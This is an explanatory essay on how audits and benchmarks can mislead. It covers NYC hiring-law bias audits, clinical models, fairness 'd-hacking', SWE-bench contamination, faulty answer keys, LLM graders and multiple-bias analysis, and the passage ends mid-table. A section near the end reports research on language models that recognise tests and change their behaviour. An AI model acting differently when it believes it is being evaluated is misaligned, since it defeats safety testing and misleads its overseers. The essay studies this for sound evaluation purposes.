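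The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In one of their examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 75%, so the employer fails. Another employer hires 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 percentage points, and passes with a ratio of 81%.

The rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though developers sometimes treat it as if it were. The US Supreme Court has called it no more than a rule of thumb, and courts usually also ask whether a difference is statistically significant. A ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

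Passing one check can still excuse an employer from another. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies do not require an employer to validate a selection test, which means showing that it is related to the job, if the test has no adverse impact. This is close to what critics of single corrections fear, although the agencies intended the rule to focus on serious discrepancies, not as proof that a test works.

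A developer can also pass by changing the test data. Suppose a model accepts 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in a test set, so the women's acceptance rate is 67% of the men's. If the developer adds six well-qualified women whom the model accepts, the women's rate rises to 26 out of 106, which is 82% of the men's. Neither the model nor its effect on real applicants has changed. Raghavan and Kim warn that rules based on such tests give companies an incentive to curate their data like this.

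Even an honest test on real applicants can miss a problem. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give the example of an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates. The ratio of the two hiring rates is 1, but the test does not show why only two women applied. They also imagine a company with such a poor reputation for hiring women that only strong female candidates apply. If it accepts men and women at equal rates, a model trained on its decisions may learn to require more of women, and the equal rates will hide this. Two of the three work for Eticas, which sells a broader kind of audit, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

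### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports.

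| An audit must report | An audit need not show |
|---|---|
| Selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two | That the tool predicts who will do the job well |
| For tools that give scores, the share of each group above the median score | Rates at the score the employer actually uses as a cutoff |
| Each group's "impact ratio", its rate divided by the highest group's | That any ratio reaches 80% |
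| How many people are missing from the figures because their sex or race is unknown | Results by age or disability, or for groups that make up less than 2% of the data |

The median can be a poor guide to how employers use a tool. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But an employer who interviews only the top 5% could still interview mostly men.

The law also allows auditors to combine data from several employers, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. When there is not enough real data, auditors may use test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put a similar share of every group above the median, however biased the real tool is.

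Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 80%. If another 20 applicants did not give their sex and all of them were women, the rate for women could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 were selected, and the ratio could be from 67% to 100%. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 80%. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the people with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

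### How people described the results

Companies based broad claims on these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which this auditor reported a failure.

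Some early news reports also wrongly said that the law required companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

These examples show people drawing a much wider conclusion than an audit supports, but not that readers believed it. Vendors have a commercial reason to exaggerate, and later news coverage described the law as largely a failure, so at least some journalists were not reassured for long. More than half of the audits (53%) also contained at least one impact ratio below 80%, so anyone who read the figures and not just the vendor's summary would have seen a reason to ask questions.

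### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In testimony on a later bill, the department said it had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller examined this work and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools never reached DCWP. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. DCWP also found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

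The Comptroller found that DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and more money, and businesses should expect its enforcement to be more aggressive in general.

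Better enforcement would make employers follow the law, but the law would still not require anyone to show that a tool can identify good workers.

### Clinical tools that predict something else

Developers may know about a remaining problem and still describe their model in a way that hides it. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues) examined ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, about tools that use the text of medical records to help doctors make decisions. For each paper, it compared what the model predicted with what the model would have to predict to meet its clinical goal. The two did not match in three of the ten papers.

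| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict | How the paper summarised the model |
|---|---|---|
| Give patients with lower back pain the best treatment | Which treatment patients were referred to | Suggests "optimal treatments" |
| Prioritise ear, nose and throat referrals according to official criteria | Priorities that staff had assigned in the past, not always by those criteria | Categorises referrals based on the criteria |
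| Find undiagnosed depression in cancer patients | Depression that doctors had diagnosed | Identifies patients at risk of depression |

In all three cases, the researchers knew about the problem and discussed it in their papers. They used the data they had because better labels were unavailable or too expensive, and because the work had other aims, such as saving time or testing whether an extra source of data improved predictions. The back-pain study found that adding information from doctors' notes made the model more accurate, but the model was still predicting referrals. Nobody had followed the patients to see which treatment worked.

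A hospital manager or another developer who reads only the summary could gain false confidence, though these developers did not have it themselves. Kernahan and colleagues did not test whether such readers were misled, and three papers out of ten in one narrow field cannot show how common the problem is. Their study does show how a paper can report a limitation in its body but omit it from its abstract without anyone concealing it.

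### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If doctors act on a model's predictions, their actions can help make those predictions come true. Monitoring the model after hospitals start using it may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 200 cancer patients as likely to die within a year. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat all the patients intensively. Afterwards, they stop treating the flagged patients because they expect treatment to fail.

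| | Deaths among 100 flagged patients | Deaths among 100 other patients | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors used the model | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| After doctors used the model | 90 | 20 | 85% |

The model's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points because 30 more patients die. An audit that compared its predictions with recorded deaths would show an improvement, even with perfect labels and a representative sample. It would miss the treatment effect, which is that treatment would have saved those 30 people. To find the harm, an auditor would have to compare the patients' outcomes with what would have happened without the model, for example by introducing it in some randomly chosen wards first.

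Models can change the population they assess in other ways. *D-Hacking*, by Black, Gillis and Hall, cites research showing that health-care systems meant to reduce hospitalisation can change their own patient population over time and become unfair as a result.

### Fairness results that depend on the test

Black and colleagues focus mainly on fairness corrections that work on one set of data and fail on another. They use "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, to mean choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and both can happen by accident.

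To demonstrate this, they trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, with a correction meant to equalise selection rates between women and men. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times. The table compares each model's average gap in selection rates with its gap on the one split where logistic regression did best.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the chosen division |
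|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two, but the fairest on the chosen division. A developer who ran only that test would have picked the worst model in good faith. Someone who ran all ten tests could still have misled readers by publishing only the most flattering result.

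Black and colleagues then trained and tested models on one part of Boston and tried them on another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, while its accuracy improved from 82% to 92%. Someone who monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had transferred successfully. The gap also widened for the other three models, and for all four in a similar test on census data about income. Black and colleagues chose these examples to show that the problem is possible, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

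Outside auditors often also have to accept whatever data a company gives them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how much this matters. One of their models predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and it was somewhat more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders. A quarter of the simulated audits with samples of 500 people pointed to bias against white people instead, as did more than a tenth of those with samples of 1,000.

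Synthetic data was worse, leading auditors to underestimate every disparity that Zaccour and colleagues tested. One popular generator made the models look fair whether the true disparity was small or large. An auditor who received such data could report no problem in good faith.

### The case for narrow audits

An audit that measures one thing is easier for other people to check than a broad assessment. The Comptroller could find problems that DCWP had missed, and Gerchick and colleagues could compare the work of 11 auditors, because the law specifies which figures an audit must contain. A requirement to show that a tool was "valid" in every respect would be much harder to enforce, since auditors could disagree about what "valid" meant.

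Simple figures can also be enough to show that something is wrong. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had no access to the model or its input data, only tables of the algorithm's past decisions by gender, but those tables served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, tables like these gave accurate results even after random noise was added to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise unusually heavy.

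Raghavan and Kim point out that comparing selection rates also avoids the problem of biased labels, because it doesn't use labels. It can also push companies to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

Some narrow audits have led to action. After the 2019 audit, the manufacturer of the US care-programme algorithm helped to test new labels. New York's law has led to less action so far, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement under it.

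These are good reasons to keep narrow audits, and most of the evidence against them concerns how people respond to a passing result. People usually investigate a poor result further, for example by asking whether the difference is due to chance or whether the job justifies it. They often stop after a good result, as the 1978 guidelines allow when a selection test has no adverse impact. Under that rule, the random hiring tool would escape further scrutiny. An employer could avoid this mistake by reporting that the tool selected women at 95% of the rate for men, among applicants whose sex was known, and by testing separately whether the people it selects do the job well.

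## Does the critique apply to tests of language models?

Guerdan and colleagues' critique was about models that predict outcomes for people, such as heart attacks or unemployment. Extending it to tests of language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, is fairly natural because three of the four researchers have since studied unreliable ratings and skewed samples in such tests.

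A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The threats to its validity differ from the threats to the validity of a hospital's model.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or unfair grading | The benchmark marks correct answers as wrong | Usually lowers it |
| Contamination | The model saw the test questions or answers during training | Raises it |
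| Poor representation | The tasks cover only part of the ability the test is named after | The score may be right for the tasks but misleading about the ability |
| Test recognition | The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Could raise or lower it |

Wrong answer keys and contamination usually push a score in opposite directions, so correcting only one of them can leave the score further from the truth. Wrong answers in a key are easier to find than missed diagnoses in medicine, because an expert can often check the key, but nobody can go back and observe an undiagnosed heart attack.

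### How developers repaired SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken.

Some of these tests were unfair. In one task, the description said that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to produce a warning worded exactly as the original programmers had agreed in a discussion the model could not see.

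OpenAI and the benchmark's creators set out to remove such tasks. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reported that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. A task was excluded if any of the three raised a serious objection. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct fixes. Altogether, 68.3% of tasks were excluded, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

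GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, which could explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The two scores imply that GPT-4o could solve only about 8% of the excluded tasks.

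The review did not address contamination. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks", because the projects and their fixes were public. Scores on the benchmark nevertheless became a standard part of announcements of new models.

### What was still wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described a second audit. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

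| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the fix that the description does not require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

That is 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. The 2024 review was meant to remove this kind of fault, so it did not fully correct even the threat it targeted.

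OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI published examples but not a count, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

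The two faults also made each other worse. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify. A model working from the description alone would almost certainly fail. But GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter in a later version, and it solved the task. In all, it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of its solutions may have been lucky guesses, but unfair tests clearly make leaked answers more valuable.

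There is also some evidence of false confidence here. The research group Epoch AI had earlier reviewed SWE-bench Verified and was "confident" that only 5–10% of its tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had already checked every task. This is close to step 5 of the argument, in which people take a successful correction as evidence that the whole thing is sound. OpenAI's later count suggests that the estimate was too low. This is only one case, however, and Epoch AI acknowledged that human checks are never perfect. Its page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

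OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, though it calls that benchmark "not perfect". OpenAI's probe found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Corrected answer keys

Correcting an answer key can change scores substantially. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts removed faulty questions from several physics benchmarks and corrected the grading of models' answers. The table shows average scores over four attempts on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

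| Model | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% |

On three other benchmarks, which drew their questions from public sources, scores rose by an average of 46 points, to between 85% and 95%. The auditors examined 152 cases on these benchmarks and blamed the model for only four. On two of the benchmarks, most of the errors came from automatic graders that follow fixed rules. The original scores badly understated the models' abilities.

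The corrected scores may still be somewhat inaccurate. An audit that looks for the causes of apparent failures will miss wrong answers that a grader accepted, and a better answer key does not show whether a model had already been trained on the public questions.

The order of the two models in the table did not change, although the gap between them grew from 0.3 to 3 points. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine models on the original labels and on labels corrected by experts. Scores were generally higher on the corrected labels, and the ranking of the models changed.

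Errors in the answer key can also hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. They found that leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks, including primary-school maths problems. Suppose that a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 30 of those answers are marked wrong because of errors in the key. It scores 96%, and a developer who knows that the key is unreliable may dismiss all 40 apparent errors as noise. Removing the 30 faulty questions raises the score to 99% and leaves only the 10 genuine errors.

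Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the errors along with the questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors with a statistical method from educational testing. One reward model they tested agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model is unlikely to agree with wrong labels so often unless it has learned the benchmark's answers, and Land and Bikel consider the result consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. Correcting the labels would remove the credit this model got for matching wrong answers, but not any credit it got for remembering right ones.

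### Rewriting questions that a model has seen

The usual remedy for contamination is to change the questions so that a memorised answer no longer helps. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this. They took ten models that showed no sign of having been trained on any of five benchmarks, then trained them on the test questions to compare each model before and after contamination.

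They measured two properties of each remedy:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and rewritten versions.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which contamination does not change the model's result.

Earlier studies had mostly compared overall accuracy, which can mislead. A model that gets questions 1 and 2 right on the old test and questions 4 and 5 right on the new one has the same accuracy on both, but the tests may measure different things.

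The table shows some results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the models had trained on the benchmark alone for three rounds.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.2% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Translate into Chinese | 76.1% | 85.5% |
| Combine six kinds of rewording and changes to the answer choices | 68.6% | 88.9% |
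| Write a new question that requires analysis | 66.6% | 96.4% |

Small changes to the questions preserved the test but did almost nothing about contamination. None of the 16 remedies that kept a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged questions on every benchmark. The four remedies that used newly written questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but they had low fidelity, so the result was partly a different test.

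Low fidelity doesn't prove that the new questions are bad, but some of them were. One benchmark includes the question "At what age can you vote?" A version rewritten to address contamination specified the United States, which made the answer in the key wrong. Another rewrite turned a simple question about the products of a chemical reaction into a much harder one that compared the reaction with others.

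A remedy can fail on one benchmark and succeed on another. Translation into Chinese barely helped on MMLU, but on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places, it raised resistance from 60% to 96% while fidelity stayed at 96%. The models had only 3 to 34 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

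A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key has no errors and the model has never seen its questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and assess how well each one supported its claims about abilities such as reasoning.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to test | 78.2% |
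| Presents evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Even among papers that defined the ability they tested, almost half used a contested definition, as with "harmlessness".

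Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not show how it would handle harder ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require answers in a particular format. A model may solve the problem but lose the mark for formatting the answer badly.

The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

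SWE-bench Verified shows that repairing individual tasks can leave other threats to validity in place. Removing unfair tasks did not make the set more varied, because all 500 tasks come from the same 12 Python projects. The reviewers also estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can design a large program from scratch.

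### Language models as graders

Many tests require open-ended answers, such as a helpful reply to a customer, that can't be checked against an answer key. Developers often use another language model to grade these answers because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that such graders can give the same text different scores on different runs, and that the scores are "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Averaging several runs would reduce this inconsistency, but not systematic error.

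Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its ratings with human ones. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how this can lead developers to choose the wrong grader when more than one rating is reasonable but raters have to pick one.

Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not. They find 60 clear. They think the other 40 could reasonably go either way, but they choose "toxic" when they have to decide. Grader A agrees with them about all 60 clear comments and also finds the other 40 ambiguous, but chooses "not toxic" for those. Grader B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong and considers the ambiguous ones definitely toxic.

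| Comparison with human raters | Grader A agrees on | Grader B agrees on |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must choose one rating | 60 comments | 90 comments |
| Everyone may mark both ratings as reasonable | 100 comments | 50 comments |

The usual check would favour grader B, which interprets the comments less accurately. Guerdan and colleagues tested this check in experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, it selected a grader that performed 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every reasonable answer.

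Another threat is that the raters may differ from the people who will use the system. In work on doubly robust estimation, Guerdan and colleagues compared their joint method with RePPI, a form of prediction-powered inference. RePPI corrects for the grader's errors but not for an unrepresentative sample of raters or for raters dropping out. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating.

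| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePPI: corrects the grader only | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Joint method, standard weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Joint method, improved weights | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Correcting only the grader left the intervals far too unreliable, even at realistic dropout rates. In the original DICES study, for example, the organisers excluded 15% of raters for failing attention checks.

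But the standard joint correction did worse than RePPI on DICES. It estimates the mismatch between raters and users separately from the dropout rate and divides one estimate by the other, which gives unstable weights when the data include text. The improved version estimates the combined weight directly. Its intervals were wider than RePPI's, which explains part of its success, but its average error on DICES was also half as large as RePPI's. In the PRISM test, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings.

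Neither of these two methods addresses the threat that the other does. Letting raters mark several answers does not make them representative of users, and the joint method treats each person's single rating as correct. In an earlier version of the grader paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues warned that forcing raters to choose one answer also casts doubt on prediction-powered inference, because it relies on the same human ratings.

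### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. This matters most for safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers still can't guarantee that AI agents will do what they should, and that recent incidents show they sometimes don't.

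A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic looked for cases where recognition did change behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results.

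Fixing a test's content does not by itself stop a model from recognising the test and behaving differently. A corrected answer key affects only the grading, which happens after the model has responded. A rewritten question may keep the model from relying on a memorised answer but still look like a test question. Developers would have to make the test hard to distinguish from real use, or show that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

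### When the old conclusions stand

A faulty benchmark can still be good enough to compare models if its faults affect all of them equally. Suppose 16 of 100 coding tasks are impossible, and one model solves 75 of the other 84 while another solves 67. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first.

Contamination can reverse this order if it affects one model more than the other. If the weaker model has seen the fixes for 10 of the impossible tasks, it scores 77 and overtakes the stronger one. Removing the impossible tasks restores the correct order, with 89% for the stronger model and 80% for the weaker. This single repair is enough here because the leaked fixes helped only on the impossible tasks. It would not be enough if the weaker model had also memorised fixes for the fair tasks.

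Some repairs also change very little. When Sun and colleagues replaced words in MMLU questions with synonyms, models that had not seen the test got the same result on more than nine in ten questions, so their original scores were about as informative as the new ones.

Bean and colleagues reach a similar verdict on GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that contamination had inflated their scores. The reviewers still call GSM8K "generally valid" as a test of primary-school maths. They are more doubtful that the same scores measure logical reasoning in general.

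## How can several threats be evaluated together?

Evaluating several threats together requires naming them, testing them in combination, allowing for unknown error rates, and deciding what the results justify. Many of the methods come from epidemiology, where researchers have long worked with health records that have several faults.

### Questions to answer before building a model

Coston and colleagues outlined a protocol of questions for an organisation to answer before it adopts a predictive model. They illustrated it with imaginary answers from a child-welfare agency that wants help deciding which reports to investigate.

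| Part | Sample question | Answer for child welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | What is the decision, and when is it successful? | Whether to investigate a report. Leaving a family alone succeeds if the child is not at risk. |
| Construct validity | What would you ask an oracle who knew the future? | Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year? |
| Construct validity | Which outcomes do the data contain, and how do they differ from the oracle's answer? | New calls to the hotline, which people can make when there is no harm, and removals from home |
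| Internal validity | Which features could plausibly raise or lower the risk? | Earlier findings of neglect; regular care from a grandmother |
| External validity | How will future cases differ from past ones? | A 2019 rule made teachers and sports coaches report suspicions, so there are more calls |
| Trade-offs | What would a model add? | A summary of records that staff have no time to read |

The oracle question is useful because it makes people describe the target outcome before they look at what the data contain. In this example, the comparison shows a fault in each available label. The agency knows about new calls for every family, but a call is a poor sign of harm and is more likely for poor families and families of colour. It knows about removals only for families it investigates, so switching from calls to removals would replace label error with selection bias. Further questions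 address whether the decision itself affects the outcome.

Developers use ordinary checklists to confirm that they have done everything necessary before releasing a model. Coston and colleagues criticise this approach because it presupposes that the model will be released. Under their protocol, developers consider whether a model is appropriate at all. The agency could decide that neither label is a close enough proxy for harm and not build a model.

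The protocol's main demand is time, because managers, frontline staff and community members are meant to take part as well as developers. It is still an outline, with the detailed questions and the testing left to later work. It will also miss any threat that none of the participants thinks of.

### Comparing the data with an ideal trial

A more systematic way to find threats is to compare the study with an imagined perfect experiment. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call this experiment the ideal trial in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*. The ideal trial has an unlimited, representative sample, random assignment, complete follow-up and no measurement error. They applied the idea to an Australian study of 5,279 infants, asking whether any breastfeeding in the first year affects a child's risk of asthma at age six.

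| Part of the study | Ideal trial | Actual study | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | All Melbourne newborns who could be breastfed | Infants aged 11–15 months whose parents agreed to take part and understood English | Unrepresentative sample |
| Assignment | Random | Parents' own choice | Unrecorded influences, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy |
| Feeding | Known exactly | Parents' reports | Errors in the reports |
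| Asthma | A doctor's diagnosis, supported by a lung test | Parents' reports, missing for many families | Label error and missing outcomes |

They then draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to help show how the faults are related. For example, parents of a sick child may be more likely to stay in the study, so whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself.

A hospital could compare its heart-attack records with an ideal trial in the same way. Comparing them part by part makes a familiar threat harder to overlook, but the evaluator still has to know how staff collected the data. If nobody mentions that one clinic gives every patient an electrocardiogram, the comparison may not reveal it.

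### Testing every combination of corrections

An evaluator can test several corrections together in a factorial design, running the analysis with every combination of corrections switched on and off. The hospital planning the size of its care programme had two faults to correct, missed diagnoses and a skewed sample, so it needed four runs. The true average risk was 20%.

| | Sample uncorrected | Sample corrected |
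|---|---|---|
| Labels uncorrected | 20% | 16% |
| Labels corrected | 25% | 20% |

Correcting the labels alone adds 5 points, and correcting the sample alone subtracts 4. If neither effect depended on the other, both corrections together would give 20 + 5 − 4 = 21%. They actually give 20%, so the interaction is

20 − 25 − 16 + 20 = −1 percentage point.

Correcting the labels adds 5 points in the skewed sample but 4 in the corrected one. This interaction disappears if the hospital uses ratios instead of differences, because correcting the labels multiplies the estimate by 1.25 in both samples. Publishing all four estimates is therefore safer than reporting only whether the errors interact.

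The interaction is also much smaller than the 5-point error from correcting only the labels. An evaluator who found no interaction could still be wrong to make just one of the corrections.

Testing every combination of corrections takes 4 runs for two corrections, 32 for five, and 1,024 for ten, because each extra correction doubles the number. An evaluator can save time by testing only the 45 pairs among ten corrections, but will miss any effect that appears only when three are combined. Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the calculation uses four estimates. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points.

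A factorial table does not show which estimate is right. The hospital should trust the lower right-hand figure only if both corrections are sound and no third fault remains.

### Why changing one thing at a time is not enough

Analysts often start from their best guess for every uncertain quantity, then change one at a time, resetting each before changing the next. The hospital would get the estimates of 20%, 25% and 16% this way, but not the estimate with both corrections made together.

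Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show that changing one quantity at a time covers few of the possible combinations. Suppose that two quantities can each vary from −1 to 1, so that their possible combinations form a square. Varying each one separately from the centre produces test points in the shape of a cross. These points all lie within a circle of radius 1, which fills π/4, or 79%, of the square and leaves out the corners, where both quantities are extreme.

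With more quantities, the square becomes a cube and the circle becomes a ball.

| Uncertain quantities | Share of the combinations inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Even these figures are generous, because the test points lie only on a few lines through the ball.

UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article on Saltelli's research, reports that about 96% of sensitivity analyses in 2014 failed to explore combinations of inputs. It gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only when several inputs take particular values together.

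The article's title is stronger than the geometry supports. An untested combination matters only if something different happens there. Changing one quantity at a time works well when each quantity has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but an evaluator can't find out whether that is true without testing some combinations. UABDivulga recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over the whole range of combinations.

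### Adding known errors to trial data

Factorial tests are most informative when the evaluator knows the right answer. In a semi-synthetic test, the evaluator knows it because they take data from a randomised trial, treat the recorded outcomes as true and add errors of a known size. Guerdan and colleagues did this with data from the Oregon insurance lottery and the job-training study.

Guerdan and colleagues changed labels artificially instead of comparing a real proxy with a real target. They did so because the exact relationship between two recorded outcomes may be unknown, researchers cannot vary its strength, and few randomised trials record several proxies for the same outcome. They acknowledge that artificial errors are less realistic.

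Guerdan and colleagues changed labels at the same rate for everyone who received the same decision, which is what their method assumes. A harder test would make label errors more common among women or sicker people and measure how quickly the method's accuracy falls. It could also vary the selection bias, which the original test kept fixed. Testing three levels of each fault would require nine combinations, and would show whether a correction that works when both faults are mild still works when both are severe.

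A semi-synthetic test can't detect a threat that the evaluator did not add, or an error that was already in the trial. If doctors in Oregon failed to diagnose some chronic conditions, the test treats those patients as healthy.

### When nobody knows the error rates

Outside such tests, evaluators rarely know how large each error is, and an ordinary confidence interval covers only random error. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, argued that readers then have to judge the other errors informally, and often do so badly when random error is small. For example, an estimate from a very large set of health records can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong.

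Multiple-bias analysis puts these judgements into the calculation. Lash, Fox and Fink wrote a textbook on this kind of analysis, and *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes it in three steps:

1. Decide which biases are likely.
2. Use expert knowledge and validation studies to set a range of plausible sizes for each one.
3. Draw a value from every range, correct the estimate with those values, and repeat this thousands of times.

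The spread of the corrected estimates shows how much the answer depends on what nobody knows.

Suppose the hospital knows only that doctors miss between 10% and 30% of heart attacks, and that high-risk people make up between 40% and 60% of the population. The recorded risks are 8% for low-risk people and 24% for high-risk people. For each combination of miss rate and high-risk share, the hospital averages the two recorded risks, weighted by each group's share of the population, and divides the result by one minus the miss rate.

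| High-risk share of population | 10% missed | 20% missed | 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
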